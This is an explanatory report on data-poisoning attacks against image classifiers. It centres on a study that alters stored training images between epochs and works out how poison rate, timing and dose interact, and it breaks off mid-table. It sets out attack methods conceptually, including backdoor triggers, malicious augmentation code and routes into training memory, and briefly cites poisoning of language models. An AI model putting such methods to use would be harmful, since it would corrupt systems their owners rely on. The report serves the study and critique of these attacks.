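# Poisoning an image classifier's training data during training: how the rate, timing and trigger matter

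## How image classifiers are trained and what poisoning changes

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples, the system's owner unknowingly trains on them, and the trained system makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues observe that most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

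### Ordinary training

Training starts from a set of images, each with a label that names its class. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers use constantly in this field, has ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifier itself is usually a neural network: a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Pixel values go in, and one score per class comes out. The scores can be any real numbers, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

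$$P_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and people commonly read that probability as the network's confidence. Confidence can change without affecting accuracy. If the top probability for a correctly classified image drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the classifier still gives the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

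Classifier training normally measures how wrong the network is on an image with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P_y$, where $y$ is the labelled class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the label names the first class and 2.41 if it names the third. The derivative of this loss with respect to each score is $P_k - 1$ for the labelled class and $P_k$ for every other class. Moving against the derivative raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the rest. The upward push is 0.33 when the label is the first class and 0.91 when it is the third. So a wrong label on an image that the network already classifies correctly produces a larger push than the right label would, and the training procedure does not check which label is true.

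The training program does not compute this for all images at once. It takes a small batch $B$, averages the gradient of the loss $\ell$ over the batch, and moves the weights $w$ a short step in the opposite direction, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_w\, \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

Then it takes the next batch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines an epoch as one full pass over the training set. With batches of 100, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 500 steps. The experiments in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran for 40 epochs, so every image went through the network 40 times. Most descriptions of poisoning leave out this repetition, but because the program reads the same stored images in every epoch, someone could change them between readings.

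A large network can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them does not show that it will classify new images well. Practitioners therefore split their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and tracking progress, and a test set for the final evaluation. Since the weights do not depend on the test images, the error on those images is a fair estimate of the error on new ones. The owner of a poisoned classifier often relies mainly on accuracy on held-out images to notice a problem, and how useful that accuracy is depends on whether those images are clean.

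### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion, which happens after training. An evasion attacker leaves the weights alone and alters the input, for instance by putting black and white stickers on a road sign so that a trained classifier misreads it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Poisoning changes the weights indirectly, through the training data, and can cause mistakes on inputs that nobody has altered.

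Backdoor attacks happen partly during training and partly at test time. The attacker plants a pattern in the training images and later adds the same pattern to a test input. Vassilev and colleagues note that these are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

The same taxonomy traces poisoning back to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms, and lists a few incidents outside the laboratory since then: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and mislabelled ransomware on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All of these systems kept learning from new data after release, and the poison arrived as ordinary user submissions. This is good evidence that attackers exploit repeated training when they can supply data for it, but much weaker evidence about image classifiers trained once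 on a fixed collection, where the attacker has to get poisoned data into the collection by other means.

### Three aims

The NIST taxonomy and the survey by Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning by what the attacker wants.

*Indiscriminate* poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, is meant to make the classifier worse on ordinary inputs. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs by a straight boundary. The attacker adds training points that rotate the boundary until clean stop signs fall on the speed-limit side. Written as mathematics, the attacker looks for a poisoned set $D_p$ that solves

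$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup D_p, w)$$

where $D$ is the clean training data, $V$ a set of clean validation images and $L$ the average loss. The inner problem is the owner's honest training run. The outer one is the attacker, who wants the weights that come out of that run to do badly. This is hard to solve for a deep network, because each candidate $D_p$ affects the outer loss only through a whole run of training. Cruder methods avoid the optimisation by flipping labels at random, but Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that attacks of this simple kind are weak and often fail against deep networks.

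*Targeted* poisoning aims at one test image, or a handful. The inner problem stays as it was, and the outer one becomes

$$\min_{D_p}\; \ell(x_t, y_p; w^*)$$

where $x_t$ is the image the attacker cares about and $y_p$ the wrong class it should land in. Xu and colleagues ran this attack on the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10, pushing each image towards each of the nine other classes, with poison amounting to 1% of the training set. They trained eight networks from fresh random weights for every one of the 900 combinations. On average the attack succeeded in 78.94% of the runs, though the average conceals a wide spread: 58.67% of the combinations worked every time, while 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of runs. These attackers also knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could expect.

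*Backdoor* poisoning gives the classifier a hidden rule. It behaves normally on ordinary images and gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. The NIST glossary uses the example of a square of white pixels: after a successful attack, any picture with the square in it comes out as the target class. In the notation of *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker picks a random fraction of the training images and makes the replacement

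$$(x_i, y_i) \mapsto (x_i + \eta_\phi(x_i),\; t)$$

where $\eta_\phi(x_i)$ is the change that carries the trigger (and has nothing to do with the learning rate) and $t$ is the target class. In its simplest form this needs no optimisation at all. BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, used a small fixed patch.

The names for these attacks vary between papers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call the indiscriminate kind "untargeted". *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses only two groups, indiscriminate and targeted, and counts backdoors as targeted. A claim that "targeted" attacks need very little poison may therefore be about misclassifying a single photograph of a plane or every image with a white square on it.

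### Three kinds of access

An attacker also needs a way to reach the data, and the assumptions here differ more than the shared word "poisoning" suggests.

The mildest assumption is that the attacker can *add samples before training*. Anyone who can post pictures on the web or contribute to a public dataset may be able to do this, without breaking into anything, if the owner collects images from such places. Lu and colleagues work in this setting because they consider it the more realistic one. The attacker cannot change or remove the clean images, so the poisoned share never reaches 100%, however many images they add. For example, adding 500 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 makes the poisoned share 500 out of 50,500.

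*Changing stored samples before training* removes that limit, since every altered image replaces a clean one. It also requires much more of the attacker. Lu and colleagues call the assumption "perhaps less realistic" because somebody must already have compromised the owner's database. They note that it is natural when people alter their own pictures before releasing them so that nobody can usefully train on them.

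*Changing data while training runs* requires access to the training machine, or to storage that the training program keeps reading from. Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*, assume an attacker who can reach the data structures that hold the images between epochs but knows nothing about the network's design. The attacker must be able to write to those structures at the right moments, and the program must then read the altered copies rather than a protected original. An attacker with this much access may also be able to change the code or the weights. Al-qudah and colleagues argue that the images are still worth targeting because developers check their data carefully before training and rarely look at it again once the run has started. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often developers check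 their data.

If the owner instead outsources the whole job, a dishonest trainer controls the data, the code and the schedule, and the owner may never learn which images were used for training. The owner can still check the finished classifier on their own validation images. A backdoored model could pass this check, but Cinà and colleagues conclude that an indiscriminate attack makes no sense here, because the model's visibly poor accuracy would make it fail.

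### What happens to the labels

In a *label-changing* attack, the attacker gives some training images a wrong label. If the attacker changes only the labels, the attack is a label flip. The attacker may also alter the pixels, as in the usual backdoor attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, uses the term "dirty-label" for backdoors whose training images carry the wrong label. Someone who looks through the training set could, in principle, notice that these images don't match their labels.

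In a *clean-label* attack, every altered image keeps a label that looks correct to a person. The attacker typically changes pixel values too slightly for anyone to notice. This matters when the owner's staff or an automatic process labels the images after they arrive. Research on targeted poisoning concentrates on the clean-label case because, as Vassilev and colleagues remark, an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several samples with the desired wrong label, which leaves little to study.

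An attack is clean-label only if the poisoned images still match their labels. If an attacker replaces a stored photograph of a ship with one of a dog and keeps the label "ship", the attack is not clean-label, even though no label has changed, because the dog is now mislabelled.

### Measuring the result

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The drop in clean accuracy measures the damage done by an indiscriminate attack. A backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay where it would have been without the attack, because a drop could reveal the backdoor.

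*Attack success rate* measures whether a backdoor works. The evaluator takes test images from every class except the target class $t$, adds the trigger to each, and counts how many the classifier now assigns to $t$:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered images classified as } t}{\text{all triggered images whose true class is not } t}$$

On CIFAR-10 that means 9,000 images, because 1,000 of the 10,000 test images belong to the target class. Including those would inflate the figure, since even a classifier with no backdoor would put most of them in class $t$. Without them, the baseline is still slightly above zero. A clean classifier that errs on 5% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would put about 0.6% of the other images in class $t$, and perhaps more if the trigger covers an important part of the image.

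Success rate means something different in targeted poisoning. Xu and colleagues measure the share of repeated training runs in which the model assigns one particular image to the chosen class, so a 79% success rate in their work is not comparable to 79% for a backdoor.

An attacker with access to the training data has to decide how many images to alter, when to alter them and what pattern to add. These decisions affect one another because training uses each image repeatedly. In a 40-epoch run, an image poisoned before the first epoch goes through the network 40 times in its poisoned form, while one poisoned just before the last epoch goes through once, even though each counts as one altered file.

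## An attack that alters stored images between epochs

Al-qudah and colleagues built their attack around this repetition. It alters the copies of the images that the training program holds in memory, so the owner's original files can stay clean. The word "physical" in the paper's title refers to patches that depict real objects, not to physical access to the server. Al-qudah and colleagues knew of no earlier published attack that runs between epochs. The nearest precedent they cite is a 2022 attack by Breier and colleagues, which tampers with values inside the network during training.

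### One poisoning round

Training begins normally, and the first epoch runs on clean images. The attacker then carries out a poisoning round:

1. Pick a share $p$ of the stored images.
2. Change some or all of the pixels in each one, and leave its label alone.
3. Put the altered images back in place of the old ones.
4. Wait while the program trains for another epoch on the altered collection, then start again.

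With $n$ stored images, the round after epoch $k$ picks a set $S_k$ of $pn$ different images and makes the replacement

$$(x_i, y_i) \mapsto (g(x_i),\; y_i) \quad \text{for every } i \in S_k$$

The function $g$ overwrites the pixels inside a region $A$ and keeps the rest:

$$g(x)_{u,v} = \begin{cases} x'_{u,v} & \text{if } (u,v) \in A \\ x_{u,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x'$ is the picture that supplies the new pixels. The label doesn't change and the attacker has no preferred class, so this is indiscriminate poisoning, which Al-qudah and colleagues call "non-targeted".

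Altered images stay altered, so their share accumulates over the rounds. No image is picked twice within a round, but each round picks from the whole store and may include images that an earlier round already altered. These overlaps slow the growth, though the share still climbs well above $p$ if the attacker keeps going. Al-qudah and colleagues call the attack incremental for this reason, and expect the build-up to make even a low rate effective.

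A second setting, $\beta$, controls how often the attacker poisons the stored images, and ranges from 1 to the number of epochs. At $\beta = 1$, the attacker poisons images after every epoch. At the maximum, the attacker does so only once, after the first epoch, and the altered images stay in place until training ends. Al-qudah and colleagues do not state the rule for values in between, but both extremes are consistent with poisoning after the first epoch and then every $\beta$ epochs. In a run of ten epochs, $\beta = 1$ gives nine rounds of poisoning that can affect the model, because a tenth would come after the last weight update.

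The single-round setting is close to ordinary poisoning before training, because the first epoch runs on clean data and the other nine run on the same partly poisoned dataset. Only the repeated version really depends on access during training.

### A patch or a whole new image

Al-qudah and colleagues tried two versions of $g$ separately. The milder version pastes a patch over part of the image. They tested the attack on photographs of eyes, so they used a patch showing a human eye to resemble the rest of the dataset. They chose the patch's size and position at random, without optimising either.

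This patch is not a trigger, because it can land on a picture of any person in the dataset, so training does not tie it to one label. Al-qudah and colleagues also did not use it after training; they measured the damage on ordinary test images. A small patch may leave the label looking correct to a person, while a large one could hide most of what identifies the eye. Because the size is random, the altered images probably include both kinds.

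The harsher version replaces the whole stored image with another picture from the training set but keeps the old label. The dataset shows 48 people. If each has about the same number of pictures, about 98% of randomly chosen replacements show the wrong person and are therefore mislabelled.

Al-qudah and colleagues write that they replace all the selected images "with another randomly selected image from the training set", which could mean a separate random draw for each image or one picture copied over all of them. A network could in principle memorise a few thousand different pictures, each with its own wrong label, but it cannot fit thousands of copies of one picture that carry 48 different labels. The best it can do then is to give each label a probability equal to its share of the copies, about 2% if the labels are equally common. They expect replacement to make the training set "highly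 redundant" and so to encourage overfitting, which fits the single-picture reading better. Their released code should settle the question.

They describe the attack as gray-box, meaning that the attacker has access to only part of the system. It requires no gradients, and the same injection code worked on all three networks in the experiment. They also say in the abstract that the attacker need not know the training data. This claim seems fair for whole-image replacement, which only copies one stored image over another, but less convincing for the patch, since somebody had to know that the images showed eyes before choosing an eye to paste over them.

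### The iris experiment

Al-qudah and colleagues studied iris recognition, which identifies a person from a photograph of an eye, because iris scanners control access to buildings and data centres. Their data came from the CASIA Iris Subject Ageing collection, which a Chinese national laboratory gathered in April 2009 and April 2013. They used the 2009 pictures from one type of sensor, a set of 37,912 images of the left and right eyes of 48 people. Some people wear glasses or have their eyes partly closed, and some pictures are very dark.

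The researchers set aside 100 random images of each person for testing, or 4,800 in all. If the other 33,112 all went into training, one round altered about 1,660 images at the lowest poisoning rate and about 6,620 at the highest. The researchers also mention cross-validation, which trains a model several times on different splits of the data, but they don't explain how it fits with the fixed test images.

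They trained three well-known image networks, DenseNet, VGG and Xception, for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01 and the cross-entropy loss. They set $p$ to 5, 10, 15 and 20%, and stopped there because, they said, 20% is typically the most that researchers in this field consider. They compared each poisoned network with an unpoisoned counterpart.

Al-qudah and colleagues judged the attack by four measures, two for effectiveness and two for stealth.

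*Average loss change* tracks whether the loss went down over the run, as it should. If $L_k$ is the loss at epoch $k$ and $T$ is the number of epochs, then

$$\text{average loss change} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=2}^{T} (L_k - L_{k-1})$$

For example, a loss that goes from 2.0 to 0.2 over ten epochs gives −0.2, and one that goes from 2.0 to 2.9 gives +0.1. The terms in the middle cancel, so only the first and last losses count. A positive value means the loss was higher at the end of training than at the start.

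*Average inference probability* is the average, over the $m$ test images, of the highest probability that the network gives to any class:

$$\text{average inference probability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_k P_k(t_j)$$

where $t_j$ is a test image. It measures confidence, and a confident wrong answer raises it as much as a confident right one.

*Training time difference* is the poisoned run's training time minus the clean run's. A long delay could reveal the attack.

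*F-score drop* is the fall in macro F-score from the clean network to the poisoned one. For a single person, the F-score combines precision (how many of the pictures that the network assigned to this person really show them) with recall (how many of this person's pictures it found):

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The macro F-score is the average of the F-scores for each of the 48 people. It is usually close to plain accuracy when every person has the same number of test images, as here.

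Al-qudah and colleagues use the F-score to measure stealth, which is unusual for an indiscriminate attack. They count a small drop as success because they want to lower the network's confidence in its answers without noticeably increasing its errors.

Whether that harms anyone depends on how the owner uses the probabilities. Suppose a door opens only when the top probability is at least 0.8. An employee whose photographs used to score 0.95 and now score 0.70 is locked out, even though the network still names the right person. But an owner who sets the threshold after training, based on the finished network's scores, would probably set it lower and avoid much of the problem. Al-qudah and colleagues mention that one aim of attacks on biometric systems is to get authorised people rejected. They did not test their networks with a threshold, so we don't know how many people the attack would lock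 out or wrongly let in.

### Results

Raising the poisoning rate or poisoning more often increased the average loss change in every comparison. When the attacker poisoned images after every epoch, the average was positive in all experiments with $p$ of 10% or more, so these networks finished training with a higher loss than they started with. With a single round of poisoning, the average was negative at every rate, so the loss still fell, but more slowly than in clean training.

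Confidence followed the same pattern. It fell in all the poisoned networks, slightly after a single round and much more after repeated ones. Al-qudah and colleagues summarise the effect on each network as follows:

| Network | Largest fall in average top probability | Average fall in macro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 15.37% | 1.2% |
| VGG | 14.68% | 1.9% |
| Xception | 24.88% | 1.5% |

They don't say whether the falls in probability are percentage points or percentages of the original value. The distinction makes little difference if the clean network was very confident. A fall of 24.88% from 0.95 leaves 0.70 if it is in percentage points and 0.71 if it is a percentage of the original value.

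The fall of 24.88% for Xception came from replacing whole images at $p = 20\%$ after every epoch. A single round of the same kind of alteration at the same rate caused a fall of about 5%. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that repetition matters. However, the repeated attack also leaves far more altered images in the store, which could explain the whole difference, so the comparison does not show that timing matters.

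The table's two columns are not directly comparable, because the first gives the worst case for each network and the second gives an average that seems to include the mild settings. Four rates, two alterations and the two frequencies that Al-qudah and colleagues discuss make sixteen poisoned settings per network. If the four harshest lowered VGG's F-score by 5 points each and the other twelve lowered it by 0.9 each, the average drop would be only about 1.9. The largest F-score drop came from VGG with whole-image replacement at $p = 20\%$ after every epoch, the same combination that affected Xception's confidence most. So the attack is probably less stealthy at full strength than the averages suggest. Al-qudah and colleagues conclude that stealth increases along with effectiveness as the attack intensifies, which is hard to reconcile with VGG's drop at the harshest setting.

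The poisoning added at most 63 seconds to a training run. On a run of several hours, few owners would notice.

The patch and whole-image replacement gave comparable results when the attacker struck only once, but replacement did more damage when the attacker struck after every epoch. The sentence that reports this calls the more effective setting "global perturbations", the paper's name for whole-image replacement, but mistakenly labels it P, the letter for the patch. The rest of the paper leaves little doubt that replacement was meant. It attaches the letter for replacement, R, to both the largest fall in confidence and the largest fall in F-score, and later lists a greater number of altered pixels among the things that strengthen the attack.

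Replacing an image changes more pixels than adding a small patch, but it also makes nearly every selected image mislabelled, while a small patch can leave the person recognisable. The comparison therefore can't establish that changing more pixels does more damage. Al-qudah and colleagues did not test replacement with a different picture of the same person, which would alter just as many pixels and keep the label correct.

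### What the experiment leaves open

The biggest gap is that Al-qudah and colleagues compared poisoned networks only with clean ones, not with networks whose data was poisoned before training. Their results show that repeated poisoning during training lowers confidence, but not that it does so more effectively than altering the files beforehand. An experiment could test this by using the same number of poisoned image presentations in two conditions, spread over the run in one and fixed from the start in the other, and then comparing the networks.

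The experiment also covers only one dataset, and possibly an easy one. Each person has nearly 800 pictures on average, all taken with the same type of sensor in the same month, and the test images are a random sample of that pool. Many test images may therefore closely resemble training images. This could keep the F-score high despite heavy poisoning, and a harder task with fewer pictures per class might show larger losses. Training for only ten epochs also leaves little time to see whether a network would recover after a single round of poisoning or deteriorate further under repeated rounds. Al-qudah and colleagues list the size of the patch and a comparison with other attacks on iris recognition as future work.

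A few errors in the paper could mislead a reader. In the abstract, Al-qudah and colleagues write that the attack flipped the sign of the "loss gradient" to positive. The average loss change turned positive, not the gradient, which has one component for each weight and so no single sign. Their formula for confidence uses argmax, which returns the most probable class, though they clearly mean that class's probability. They also write that the attack becomes more effective as $\beta$ rises, but their results show the opposite.

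### How an attacker could reach the images

The attack needs a copy of the images that persists from one epoch to the next, and whether one exists depends largely on the size of the dataset. The performance guide for the dataset library of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, recommends caching or preloading small datasets such as CIFAR-10. With some exceptions, the library automatically caches datasets smaller than 250 MiB, and CIFAR-10 takes up about 176 MiB uncompressed. The guide advises against caching large datasets, which typically do not fit in memory. Without caching, the program has to fetch the images from storage in each epoch, so the attacker would have to alter the files themselves or intercept each image before it reaches the network. The iris pictures would need about 5.7 GB at one byte per value if they were 224 by 224 pixels in colour, a common input size for such networks.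 That is far above the limit for automatic caching, but a good server could hold them in memory if the programmer chose to load them.

The attacker must also be able to write to that copy. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out that a training process normally only needs to read its dataset, so the owner can withhold permission to change it. This is an easy and sensible way to protect the files on disk, but it gives less protection to a working copy in the program's memory, which other code in the same program may be able to overwrite.

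Outside code often runs during training, commonly for augmentation. Many training programs make small random changes to each image, such as flips and crops, just before the network sees it, and programmers tend to take the code for this from public libraries. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested malicious versions of this code. In one test on CIFAR-10, their routine rotated some of the training images by 45 degrees and relabelled them. The trained network scored 94.66% on clean test images, against 94.43% without the attack, and assigned all the rotated test images to the attacker's class. The stored dataset stayed clean throughout. This work was published several months before Al-qudah and colleagues submitted their paper, so altering images during training was not a new idea in 2023. Al-qudah and colleagues added the step of writing the changes back to the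 stored images, so that they accumulate.

Al-qudah and colleagues think developers probably would not notice the attack, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give this view some support. Augmentation produces different images in every epoch, so a complete record would require a new copy of the whole dataset each time. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that hardly anyone keeps or reviews these images, and that an attacker at this point does not need to be subtle. But this argument rests on the storage a complete record would need, and it applies best to images that exist only briefly. A cached copy that should stay the same between epochs is much easier to check, because the program only has to compare it with the original.

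Malicious code could also enter through the software that runs the training. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *(A)iSpy* that owners trust this software by default because neither dataset audits nor audits of finished models cover it. They built an extension for one such system that reads and rewrites gradients during training, and an attacker with that access would have little reason to alter the images.

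An insider who can read the training program's code doesn't benefit much from an attack that works without knowledge of the network. The approach of Al-qudah and colleagues makes more sense for malicious code written in advance and released into a public library, where the author cannot know which networks it will be used with. Even then, the code would have to find the images, recognise their format and detect when an epoch ends. Al-qudah and colleagues ran the poisoning as part of their training experiments, so they showed the attack's effects once an attacker has access but didn't test how hard that access is to gain.

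### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct follow-up between 2024 and 2026, so the findings rest on the original experiment. The closest recent work is *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which also tries to worsen a network's overall performance and assumes an insider or a compromised training service. But it uses a different method, and its attacker knows the network's design and the training data.

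Li and colleagues attack a weakness of the ReLU unit, a common network component that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A unit that gets only negative inputs passes no gradient back and may stop learning. They put a copy of the network into a state meant to cause this, record its gradients for each class, and search for synthetic images that produce similar gradients. They then add these images to the training set of a fresh network before training starts.

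On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images all labelled as the same digit, equal to about 0.33% of the original total. In most cases accuracy after five epochs was about 86 to 88%, compared with about 96% for clean training. When they added 2,000 images spread over all ten digits, accuracy dipped at first and then recovered to nearly the clean level within the five epochs. They ran each condition only once, on a simple network, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, 200 tailored images lowered that network's accuracy by about nine points, while random alterations to between 5 and 20% of the iris pictures per round lowered the F-score of the three larger networks by between one and two points on average. The tasks and networks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the share of altered images is a poor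 guide to damage unless one also knows what the attacker put in them.

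## Counting the poison when the data change during training

The share of altered images is ambiguous when an attacker keeps altering them during training. Poisoning before training is usually measured by the poison ratio, which *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) defines as the number of altered samples divided by the size of the dataset. If someone alters 10% of CIFAR-10's training images before the first epoch, 5,000 images are poisoned, and they make up 10% of the images that go through the network in every epoch. One number is enough because the data don't change after training starts.

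### Four meanings of "poisoning rate"

Describing an attack that changes the training data between epochs requires four numbers. Here, a presentation is one pass of one stored image through the network, so ten epochs on 50,000 images make 500,000 presentations.

- The *per-round poisoning rate*, $p$, is the number of images altered in one round divided by the number stored.
- The *accumulated share*, $q$, is the share of stored images that the attacker has altered at least once by a given moment.
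- The *exposure share*, $e$, is the number of poisoned presentations divided by all presentations over the whole of training.
- The *absolute number* is the count of different images that the attacker has altered.

The number of poisoned examples and their percentage of the training data can give very different impressions of the same attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 poisoned documents in the training text of language models. That was 0.0035% of the text for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, which trained on over 20 times as much. It helps to report both figures because which one predicts success depends on the attack.

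Al-qudah and colleagues report only $p$. They don't calculate how many images are altered by the end of training or how often the network trains on them.

### From the per-round rate to the exposure share

The missing numbers can be calculated from how the attack picks its images. The formulas and percentages below are this report's own calculations, not results from the paper.

In each round, a given image has a probability $p$ of being among those altered and a probability $1-p$ of escaping. The attacker samples afresh each time, so the image escapes $r$ rounds in a row with probability $(1-p)^r$. Since altered images stay altered, the expected accumulated share after $r$ rounds is

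$$q_r = 1 - (1-p)^r$$

Two rounds of poisoning at 20% alter 36% of the images, not 40%, because some of the images in the second round were already poisoned. With tens of thousands of images, the actual share will be within about a percentage point of 36%.

To get the exposure share, average the accumulated share over the epochs. If the attacker poisons after every one of $E$ epochs, the network trains on clean data in epoch 1, on data from one round of poisoning in epoch 2, and on data from $k-1$ rounds in epoch $k$. So

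$$e = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{k=1}^{E}\left[1-(1-p)^{k-1}\right] = 1 - \frac{1-(1-p)^E}{Ep}$$

The last step uses the standard sum of a geometric series.

If the attacker strikes only once, after the first epoch, the share is 0 in that epoch and $p$ in all the others:

$$e_{\text{once}} = \frac{E-1}{E}\,p$$

For the ten-epoch runs of Al-qudah and colleagues, these formulas give:

| Per-round rate $p$ | Altered by the last epoch, poisoning every epoch | Exposure share, poisoning every epoch | Exposure share, poisoning once |
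|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 35% | 9% |
| 15% | 77% | 46% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 87% | 55% | 18% |

At the highest rate, only about one image in eight is still intact in the last epoch, and more than half of all presentations are poisoned. When researchers poison the data before training, they usually poison at most 20% of the dataset, so the exposure share is at most 20% too. Among the settings with poisoning after every epoch, only $p = 5\%$ keeps the exposure share within that limit.

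The exposure share also depends on the length of the run. At $p = 5\%$ after every epoch, it is about 20% over ten epochs, 56% over 40 and 80% over 100. A per-round rate is a poor measure of how much poison the network trained on unless the number of rounds and epochs is also given.

The formulas hold only if the attacker samples from all the images each round, including those already altered. An attacker who kept a list of altered images and skipped them would alter every image in five rounds at 20%, for an exposure share of 70%. The attacker in the iris experiment keeps no such list, so the exposure share is 55%.

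Neither $q$ nor $e$ measures how badly an image is damaged. In the patch version of the attack, an image picked twice gets a second patch on top of or beside the first, but still counts as one altered image. After nine rounds at 20%, the average image has received 1.8 patches. This is less of a problem for whole-image replacement, because a second replacement only swaps one unrelated picture for another.

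### Data that pass through only once

The arithmetic is different when poisoned data don't stay in the store. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied a model that keeps training on newly arriving batches. Their attacker leaves an initial stretch of training alone and then poisons the batches that follow. They calculate the share of poisoned data fed into the model as

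$$e = \frac{\text{per-batch poisoning ratio} \times \text{poisoned epochs}}{\text{clean epochs} + \text{poisoned epochs}}$$

In their example, the model trains for 40 clean epochs on CIFAR-10 and then for two epochs in which every image is poisoned. The exposure share is $100\% \times 2/42$, or about 4.76%, even though the per-batch ratio in those two epochs is 100%. They contrast this with an offline dataset, where poisoning 10% of the data means 10% of what the model trains on is poisoned.

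An average over the whole run doesn't show how concentrated the poison is. With 100 clean epochs instead of 40, the same two poisoned epochs would make up only 1.96% of the run. The model trained on nothing but poison at the end, but a reader who sees "under 5% poisoned" might think the poison was spread thinly throughout.

The formula also shows how much persistence contributes to the attack of Al-qudah and colleagues. Suppose their attacker altered 20% of the images after each epoch but restored them before the next round. Nine of the ten epochs would then contain 20% poisoned images, and the formula would give a dose of 18%. Leaving the altered images in place raises the dose to 55%, about three times as much, for the same number of rounds and the same number of images altered in each.

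### The comparison between "every epoch" and "once"

The main evidence that repeated poisoning matters comes from comparing the two schedules at the same $p$, but they differ in dose as well as timing. Poisoning after every epoch gives about 3.1 times the exposure of poisoning once at $p = 20\%$, and about 4.4 times at $p = 5\%$. For very small rates, where overlaps hardly matter, the ratio approaches $E/2$, which is five in a ten-epoch run.

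For Xception with whole-image replacement at 20%, repeated poisoning lowered confidence about five times as much as a single round did, with three times the exposure. The effect may not grow in proportion to exposure, so timing doesn't necessarily explain the rest of the difference. In the last epoch, the accumulated share was 87% with repeated poisoning and 20% with a single round, a factor of 4.3, which is closer to the difference in effect. This might mean that the last few epochs matter more than the early ones, but one comparison can't establish this.

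The results for the loss have the same problem. The loss rose in the runs with repeated poisoning at 10% or more, which had exposure shares of at least 35%. It fell in the single-round runs, which had shares of at most 18%. The difference in dose alone could explain why the loss rose in one group and fell in the other.

The loss also needs careful interpretation because Al-qudah and colleagues don't specify which images they measured it on. If they used the training images, the data behind the measure changed during the run. Repeated poisoning at 20% raises the share of altered images from 0 in the first epoch to 87% in the tenth. Images whose labels no longer match tend to have a high loss, so the average could rise even while the network improved on the intact ones. After a single round of poisoning, the share stays at 20% from the second epoch onwards, so the average can fall.

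The fairest comparison among the published settings is 5% after every epoch against 20% once, because their exposure shares are close, at 19.7% and 18%. Al-qudah and colleagues plot both settings, but their text gives a confidence figure only for the single round. They make no general claim about the loss at 5% after every epoch, though their choice of 10% as the threshold suggests that at least one network's loss was still falling at 5%. If so, that network's loss moved in the same direction under both schedules when exposure was nearly equal, as one would expect if dose mattered more than repetition. This evidence is thin because it concerns only the direction of the loss.

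The pair would be worth a closer look because the exposure shares are nearly the same, but 37% of the images in the last epoch are altered under repeated poisoning, compared with 20% after the single round. Confidence should fall by about the same amount in both cases if total exposure determines the damage, but further under repeated poisoning if recent epochs matter more.

A comparison of attack timing can still be informative when the doses are unequal. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) studies a setting in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Its CIFAR-10 experiment compares poisoning in the first 120 of 200 rounds with poisoning in the last 60. The late attack did more damage to the class it targeted, despite lasting half as long. Because the smaller dose did more harm, the difference in dose strengthens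 the case that timing matters. In the iris experiment the larger dose did more harm, so timing and dose both remain possible explanations.

### A dose-matched experiment

A better test would hold the exposure share constant and vary everything else separately. Here is one way to do it with ten epochs and an exposure share of 18%:

| Condition | Share of images altered in each epoch | Share of the store ever altered |
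|---|---|---|
| Alter the images before training | 18% throughout | 18% |
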